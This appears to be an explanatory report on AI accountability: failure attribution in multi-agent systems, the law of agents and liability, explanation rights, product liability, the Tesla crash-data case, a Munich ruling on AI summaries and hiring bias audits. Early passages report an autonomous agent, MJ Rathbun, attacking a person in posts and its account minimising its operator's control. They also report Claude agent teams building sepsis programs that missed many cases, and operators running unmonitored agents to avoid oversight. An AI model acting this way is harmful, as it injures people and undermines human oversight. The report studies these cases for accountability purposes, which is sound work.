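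An operator can avoid identifiers by giving an agent an ordinary human account. To prevent this, a site would have to detect the agent or verify all its users, and many people have good reasons to write under a pseudonym. Identifiers would therefore catch careless operators more reliably than malicious ones, who could also run an open model on their own computers, where no AI company could monitor it. A delegation record also omits what the operator told the agent after the record was made. To learn whether an operator ordered an attack, an investigator would need the messages between them, kept in a log that the operator could not alter without detection.

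A law could address the conduct itself by requiring operators to approve any post about a named person, check on a running agent at set intervals and keep a working way of stopping it. MJ Rathbun's operator would, by their own account, have failed the first duty. The EU AI Act's duties on deployers do not clearly apply to this operator, because this was a private experiment and not part of a job. Nguyen and colleagues mention two stronger measures, strict liability for humans and restrictions on using agents where nobody could answer for them.

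### How well can investigators find the agent that failed?

When several agents work on one task, perhaps for different companies, knowing who operates them is not enough to establish who is accountable for the result. Suppose the hiring vendor replaced its ranking software with a team of agents, where one summarises each application and another scores the summary. If the first turns "two years caring for a child" into "two years unemployed", the second may give a low score without making a mistake.

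*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a real case in which a team of agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passed into the final answer. Researchers who study such cases use the equivalent of the legal "but for" test. They search the log for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

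Language models can search the logs for that step, with mixed results. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, follow hand-offs between agents and details that recur in their messages to select the steps that contributed to the final result, then ask a model to judge those steps. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method named the right agent in 69.6% of the 184 failed runs in the Who&When benchmark and the exact step in 46.2%. The model was given the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, the method's best result for the exact step was 23.6%, with a different model that was not given the correct answers. It came within five steps in 36.2% of those runs.

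Much higher figures appear in the same literature, but they come from tests on errors that researchers planted. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers built one benchmark, Who&When Pro, by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run if it then failed, so the location of the error is known. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank the steps of a run and tested it on both planted and naturally occurring failures.

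| Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, 58 longer runs from Who&When | BLADE | 31.0% |
| Natural, 126 shorter runs from Who&When | BLADE | 54.0% |
| Natural, 218 runs from TraceElephant | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| Planted, three systems from Who&When Pro | BLADE | 56.6–80.9% |
| Planted, 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro | RecordRoute | 90.9% |

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a likely reason for some of the difference. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-counting classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found 95–100% of the planted errors. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those runs scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage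 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Guo and colleagues removed a similar giveaway before their tests. The results for natural failures are therefore the better guide to what an investigator could expect.

Failures with more than one cause are even harder to attribute. According to *AgentSoV* (2026), GPT-5.5's first choice was a faulty agent 84.2% of the time on the AEGIS benchmark, but it named exactly the right set of faulty agents in only 16.5% of cases. Experts may also reasonably disagree about the cause, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases that allows for more than one view. A regulator could use these tools to decide which part of a long log to read first. But they name the wrong agent in about three of every ten runs, even under favourable conditions, so they are a poor basis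 for deciding which company to fine.

### Does it help to put one agent in charge of safety?

A log may also contain no single bad step, because each agent did its own job and none looked after the result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who leave it to others to help. Here the responsibility is making sure that the whole system is safe.

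*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models. In one experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, more than the total budget of $100,000.

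The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not contact one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

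Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. When the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents disappeared. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

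Having the agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that it was responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. It raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, about as much as using a single agent. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points, and only this combination worked reliably across the models. The result fits the rule that each task in a responsibility matrix has one accountable person.

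The evidence is weaker outside the sepsis task. In a second experiment, teams built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. They scored 3 to 17 points lower on safety than single agents, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The combined remedy still left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear mainly with one older model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and two of the four work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

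A safety lead improves the team's work. But if a hiring vendor assigned one agent to compare scores for applicants with and without career breaks, a named employee would still need to receive the results and answer for what happened next.

### Is an agent a tool, a legal agent or a person?

The law has three ways to link an agent's acts to someone who can pay or be punished. The simplest is to treat the agent as a tool, so that whoever uses it is responsible for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its customer-service chatbot, which had given wrong advice, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

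The main objection is that many legal wrongs require intention or carelessness. An operator who neither ordered nor expected an attack may have had no bad intention, so the victim would have to show carelessness. In the OpenClaw case, the carelessness might lie in the combative personality file or in letting the agent publish without review. One of the people Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog, because the victim of a dog bite sues the owner. Some legal systems hold dog owners strictly liable, which means the victim doesn't have to prove intention or carelessness. A legislature could do the same for operators, but this would burden people whose agents do useful work and rarely cause harm.

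A second approach borrows from agency law, on which Mobley's case against Workday relies. An employer can be liable for what an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer did not order it. This rule fits MJ Rathbun quite well, because its operator had assigned it work that included dealing with maintainers. However, agency law assumes that the agent is a person who can agree to the role, owe duties to the person it represents and be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Judge Lin's ruling in the Workday case is consistent with this, because she treated the company, not its software, as the employers' agent.

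MJ Rathbun's account posted an objection, quoted on The Shamblog, that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can only add a note to the agent's instructions. This is wrong, since an operator can also shut the agent down, as Shambaugh later asked this agent's operator to do. A more serious difficulty is that employers are generally not liable for acts unrelated to the job. An operator could argue that attacking people was not part of a coding agent's job, and a court would have to decide how far the agent's role extended.

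The third approach would make the agent itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, and some legal scholars have proposed placing liability directly on AI systems. Supporters can point out that companies are legal persons too, although they have no feelings and can't be imprisoned. But a company owns property and has directors who stand to lose something if it misbehaves, while an agent has no property or directors unless the law requires somebody to provide them. If the law required operators to set aside a fund for each agent, victims could claim from it, but operators might then lose no more than they had paid in.

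## How does a person who was harmed get an explanation and a remedy?

The rejected applicant wants to know why the software gave her 41 points, and she may also want compensation. She would naturally ask the employer, which sent the rejection, but the vendor holds most of the evidence.

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article for privacy professionals, Piernot writes that EU law increasingly determines which organisation has to explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. One of the article's examples is a hiring filter. Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds.

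### What counts as an explanation?

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of online recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even when an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

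An employer might reply that its software only calculates a score and that a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a similar argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency that sold scores to banks. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with someone. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency wouldn't have to give the customer an explanation, and the bank usually wouldn't have the information to give one.

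The applicant's case is stronger than that, because nobody at the employer opened her application. Even if a recruiter had glanced at the score and clicked "reject", the applicant could argue that the employer had drawn strongly on the score. She may have to address her request to the employer rather than the vendor, because the GDPR places these duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. A vendor that only follows the employer's instructions may not be a controller.

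*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had given her no further information. She went back to court, and more than five years after the 2019 ruling the Court of Justice was still deciding what the company had to tell her.

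The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and show her which of her data the company used. A company cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complex. The table applies the judgment to possible replies in the hiring case.

| Employer's reply | Is it enough? | Reason |
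|---|---|---|
| "We assessed all applications carefully and fairly." | No | She cannot tell which data the software used |
| The full scoring formula | No | The Court said that a complex formula alone is not intelligible |
| A detailed list of every processing step | No | It is not concise |
| "The software used your qualifications and employment dates. You scored 41 and needed 60. Without the two-year gap, you would have scored 66." | Probably | She can see which data mattered and how a change would have affected the result |

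The last reply follows the Court's suggestion that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. But an employer could choose a convenient comparison. It might truthfully tell her that three more years of management experience would have raised her score to 61, and leave out the career break. This would arguably fail to explain the principles actually applied, but she would have no way of knowing that anything was missing.

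### Who gets to see a trade secret?

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman needed the mathematical formula, the values Dun & Bradstreet had assigned to her and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The company objected that this would reveal its trade secrets, and the list could also have exposed other people's data.

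The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires a judgement in each case.

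In the hiring case, the authority could therefore examine the scoring rule in confidence, even if the applicant received only a short explanation. This check is useful when a company's explanation is wrong, as Dun & Bradstreet's seems to have been.

### What does Article 86 of the AI Act add?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human took part in the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

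If a recruiter had read an applicant's file, the applicant could use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act without showing that the employer drew strongly on the score. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR will remain the main route for fully automated rejections. Applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 until December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring.

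Only the deployer has to give this explanation, so an employer that deploys a vendor's system may be unable to give a proper one if its contract doesn't let it see the vendor's records.

### When must a manufacturer pay for a defect?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on that day under neither directive, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

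The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, whether the customer installs it on a device or uses it over the internet, and European Union legislators explain in the preamble that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

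A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product acceptable simply by listing everything that might go wrong.

Several provisions deal with the excuses that Nissenbaum described. A manufacturer cannot use a contract or licence to limit its liability to an injured person. It must pay in full even if someone else was also at fault, unless that person was the victim or someone for whom the victim is responsible. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then dispute between themselves who should bear the cost. A company is normally still liable for a defect introduced by a later software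 update if it controlled the update.

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence may matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might use it when a model behaves in a way that nobody had seen before. According to the preamble, however, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and the behaviour causes harm. Courts will have to decide whether a developer who knew that unexpected behaviour was likely can claim that a particular instance of it was undiscoverable.

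### How can a missing log lose a case?

Suppose an insulin pump uses AI to set each dose, and one night a patient suffers brain damage from dangerously low blood sugar. The patient would normally have to prove that the pump was defective, that an injury occurred and that the defect caused it, but the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Articles 9 and 10 of the directive reduce this disadvantage in stages:

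1. The patient gives the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as hospital records and the amount of insulin left in the pump.
2. At the patient's request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the dose log. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form.
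3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
4. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect. Low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, for example by showing that the pump gave the correct dose and the patient later injected more by hand.

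Failure to disclose is one basis for presuming a defect. A court must also presume one if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. Even after disclosure, a claimant may still find it excessively difficult to prove the case, for example because the system is too complex. If the claimant can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of the two is too difficult to prove.

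The effect of a missing log therefore depends on why it is missing.

| What happened to the log | Most promising argument | What the patient must show |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer has it but withholds it | Failure to disclose | That the claim is plausible |
| The manufacturer never kept one, although the law required it | Breach of a mandatory safety rule | That the logging rule was meant to protect against this kind of injury |
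| The manufacturer never kept one, and no law required it | Excessive difficulty | That a defect or causal link is likely |

The differences follow from the wording of Article 9, which lets a court order disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal". That excludes a log that never existed. A manufacturer that deleted its log could argue that the log is no longer at its disposal either. A judge may be unwilling to let the manufacturer benefit from the deletion, but the directive does not address this directly. The problem could arise often, because the AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months, while an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

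A manufacturer therefore takes a risk if it deletes logs early to leave claimants without evidence. If a court presumes a defect, a complete log may be the manufacturer's best way to rebut that presumption.

### What happened to the crash data in Benavides v. Tesla?

An American case over Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, shows how much a claim can depend on records. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

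Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla in 2021. They wanted the "collision snapshot", the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, but Tesla told them it could not find it. Their lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who worked from a copy of the data on the car's Autopilot computer. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025). Electrek (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, testified that the car had received an acknowledgement and then "unlinked" its own copy.

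Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, according to the Post, as quoted by Pixel Envy. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, The Spokesman-Review reports. He told jurors that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention. Jurors also watched a deposition in which a Tesla engineer said the company had kept no records of Autopilot crashes until 2018, three years after it introduced the feature, according to Futurism.

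The judge, Beth Bloom, had rejected the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial. She allowed other claims to proceed and let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Fortune (2025) quotes her as writing that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had "acted in reckless disregard of human life".

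In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The first two sums were Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensation. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the full compensation, because the driver's fault would not reduce what it owed them. But the directive provides only for compensation, so the victims could not use it to claim the $200 million.

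Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and three trade associations filed a brief in support of Tesla. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) disputes that the car was defective. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot in that area, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The groups respond that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car on sale at the time would have prevented the crash. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

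The brief adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary obstacles and cause other crashes. That is a reasonable objection to one of the three features, but it hardly applies to restricting where drivers can use Autopilot. The appeal court also has to consider whether punitive damages of nearly five times the compensation are lawful.

No one can say how much the dispute over the data influenced the jury, which also heard about the car's design and warnings. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account only because a second copy of the evidence had survived in the wreck. The rejected applicant has no such copy, since the vendor and the employer hold all the records of her score.

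### Does the applicant have a claim for compensation?

The Product Liability Directive will not help her in most circumstances. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. The preamble adds that discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely economic loss should not by themselves make a manufacturer liable. Her main complaints therefore fall outside the directive, because losing a chance of a job is an economic loss and penalising a career break may be discrimination.

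She might have a claim if the rejection caused depression that a doctor diagnosed. But she would also have to show that the ranking software lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Judges may doubt that the public expects hiring software to protect applicants' mental health, and an employer could have caused the same distress by rejecting her without software.

The directive leaves other claims intact. She could seek compensation under the GDPR if somebody had broken its rules, for example by refusing her an explanation, but she would have to show that the breach harmed her. EU law against sex discrimination fits her complaint better. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right under the discrimination directives to learn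 whom the employer had hired, but that a complete refusal to give information could help establish the presumption. These rules mainly help her against the employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case, concerns whether an applicant can hold the software vendor liable.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to hold vendors liable. It would have applied to claims under national law for harm caused by someone's fault, including discrimination, and the Commission gave AI-assisted recruitment as an example. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault had led to the system's output.

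In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that the new product liability rules made it unnecessary. This is fair for injuries such as the insulin overdose, but not for harms that those rules exclude. Without the proposal, the applicant has no special EU right to demand the vendor's records in a compensation claim, and what she can obtain depends largely on the country where she sues. The proposal would also have given the vendor more reason to keep its records, because it would have known that a court could demand them. That would have helped the applicant even if she never used the new presumptions.

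### Who answers for a false AI summary?

Damage to a company's reputation also falls outside the Product Liability Directive, but a German court found a remedy in national law. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May 2026 that Google was directly responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Two related publishing companies had complained about summaries from January 2026 that associated them with fraud and subscription traps. The system had confused them with other firms. The source it listed first, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

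Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. German courts had treated search engines leniently for that reason, holding them liable only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich judges declined to extend this rule to the summaries because they evaluated the search results and presented them in new words, with their own structure and recommendations. Most importantly, the summaries contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges attributed the statements to Google because it had chosen to offer the system and only it could influence the algorithms.

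They were also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. Google could have avoided acting by saying the mistake was not obvious, even though it could have checked the summary against its sources. The publishers had reported the problem on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form, and Google asked for more information three weeks later.

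Google's lawyers also said that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that whoever makes a statement is responsible for it even if users can check it. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them.

The publishers did not need to find out why the system had confused them with other companies. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, German law allows a court to stop such a violation without proof of fault, and Google had the burden of proving that most of the damaging factual claims were true. The applicant's position is harder because her rejection email may contain no false statements, so she has to show how the software treated her.

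The remedy was an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the publishers did not seek damages in these proceedings. Google had already changed the summaries, but the judges wanted a binding order because they thought the false claims could return. Two of the publishers' complaints failed, and Google had to pay 80% of the court costs. The ruling was not final, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

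Other German courts may not follow the Munich ruling. On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court refused to treat AI summaries as Google's own statements in a case about trademarks and unfair competition, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The Berlin judges thought users would understand that the summaries came from other websites. The courts may have disagreed partly because the cases involved different areas of law. The Munich argument is strongest when a system invents a claim. If a summary accurately repeats a lie from a website, the victim can at least sue the website's owner, and there is less reason to treat the statement as Google's own.

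## Who checks what developers and operators report, and do the checks work?

An audit can find a fault in an AI system before it harms anyone, whereas courts usually hear about the fault only afterwards. The auditor examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own principles. In the hiring case, an auditor could have found the penalty by comparing applicants with and without career breaks before the employer started using the software. The vendor could then have removed the penalty.

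*Assessing AI* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025) warns that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, so the words risk losing their meaning. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and it need not involve a pass mark. A vendor that advertises "audited" software might mean only that someone briefly tried to break it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogues 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. It warns that outsiders can hardly verify claims that a product has been audited, because the field lacks common standards.

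### Who can audit an AI system?

Researchers classify audits by who carries them out, because this affects the auditor's incentives, according to the AI Now Institute. A company's own employees carry out internal, or first-party, audits. The company pays an outside firm to carry out a commissioned, or second-party, audit. Regulators, journalists and academics can carry out third-party audits without the company's consent. Companies often also call a firm they have hired a "third party", which makes it sound more independent than it is.

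| Auditor | What the auditor can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Code, training data, colleagues and unfinished versions | They share the company's interests |
| A firm the company pays | Whatever the contract allows | It may want the client's business again |
| Journalists or academics | Only what the system does from outside | They cannot trace a fault to its source |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It needs staff, expertise and a reason to look |

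Researchers without inside access have adapted a method from studies of discrimination. In those studies, Kun explains, two people who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. After many such visits, the researchers compare how landlords treated each group. A journalist could test hiring software by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year gap. This might show that the software penalizes the gap, but not whether the penalty came from old hiring decisions in the training data. Regulators can also punish what they find. Kun cites the British privacy regulator, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data.

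### How can an internal audit turn principles into tests?

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) introduces a procedure for auditing a product before its release. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. They borrowed from industries with a long history of audits, including aerospace, medical devices and finance. Each of the procedure's five stages produces documents that a later reader can check.

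| Stage | What happens | Main documents | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team states its principles, and auditors ask whom the system could harm | Statement of principles, product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment | The vendor commits itself to non-discrimination, and the auditors list parents among the people at risk |
| Mapping | Auditors find out who built what, interview them and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, system map, interview notes | An engineer explains that the software treats gaps as a sign of unreliability |
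| Artifact collection | Auditors check that the development team has documented its work | Checklist, datasheets, model cards | The datasheet does not say how many past applicants had career breaks |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system violate the principles | Test results, chart of ethical risks | Adding a two-year gap to an application lowers its score by 25 points |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers compare the results with the principles and plan repairs | Final risk analysis, repair plan, design history file, summary report | The vendor postpones the release and retrains the model |

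The auditors list possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, a method engineers use to work out how a design could go wrong and what would follow. The auditors look for ways the product could violate a stated principle. In the risk chart, they rate each risk as high, medium or low based on its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from their tests, and severity from the interviews and the social impact assessment.

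Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy with five principles, including privacy and non-discrimination. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors notice that the booths may not work for people who show emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The consultancy could add more varied faces and go ahead. Another client wants software to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the audit may lead the consultancy to cancel the project.

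The principles in an ethical charter are more useful in an audit than when developers merely read them, because auditors have to test the product against each one. But the principles don't include thresholds for passing, so if the software scores parents two points lower on average, someone still has to decide whether that violates "non-discrimination". Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask for a threshold and suggest that the field could develop some, as safety engineers have done for physical risks.

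Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. The auditors report mainly to managers, who can cancel a product but can also ignore the findings. Raji and colleagues therefore see internal audits as a complement to outside audits, which can use the documents that internal audits produce. The paper's examples are invented, so they don't show how often real managers would delay a profitable product on an auditor's advice.

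### What does New York's bias audit measure?

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

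The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. This is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, the guideline that pymetrics had promised to follow. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and continue to use the tool, although it might then face a claim under federal discrimination law.

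For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because of how auditors calculate the ratios. If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Many applicants also do not state their sex or race. Another problem, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), is that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers. The invented figures below show how much each practice can matter.

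| Practice | Figures | Published ratio | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the median | 48 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men score above the median, but only 18 women and 30 men reach the employer's cut-off | 0.92 | 0.6 at the real cut-off |
| Merging jobs | Job A selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men; job B selects 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men | 1.0 | 0.6 for women in job A and for men in job B |
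| Leaving out missing data | The tool selects 40 of 100 women, 50 of 100 men and 10 of 50 people who did not state their sex | 0.8 | 0.67 if all 50 were women |

When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for the missing data, they found that many tools could have violated the four-fifths rule. It is unclear whether the tools did, because nobody knows which groups the missing people belonged to.

A rejected applicant might not learn much even from a perfect calculation, because the law does not require auditors to examine career breaks, age, disability or pregnancy. Suppose ten in every hundred women who apply have taken a career break, and the software rejects all of them but selects half of all other applicants. It then selects 45 of every hundred women and 50 of every hundred men, so the published ratio of the two rates is 0.9, which looks reassuring.

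### How many employers published an audit?

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings for *Null Compliance* (2024). Eighteen employers had published an audit report and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

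Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, and the law had been in force for only about four months. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent after people applied. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software makes or influences decisions.

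Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters weigh a score, so companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer publishes nothing and the public cannot tell whether it has broken the law.

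New York City's law would cover the employer in the hiring case if it were in the city, because its system rejected people on their scores alone. The employer could try to avoid the law by asking recruiters to glance at each application and then describing the score as one factor among several. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, quotes an auditor who said many employers were making a similar argument. An earlier draft of the rules would have covered most such tools. Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers in their study. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

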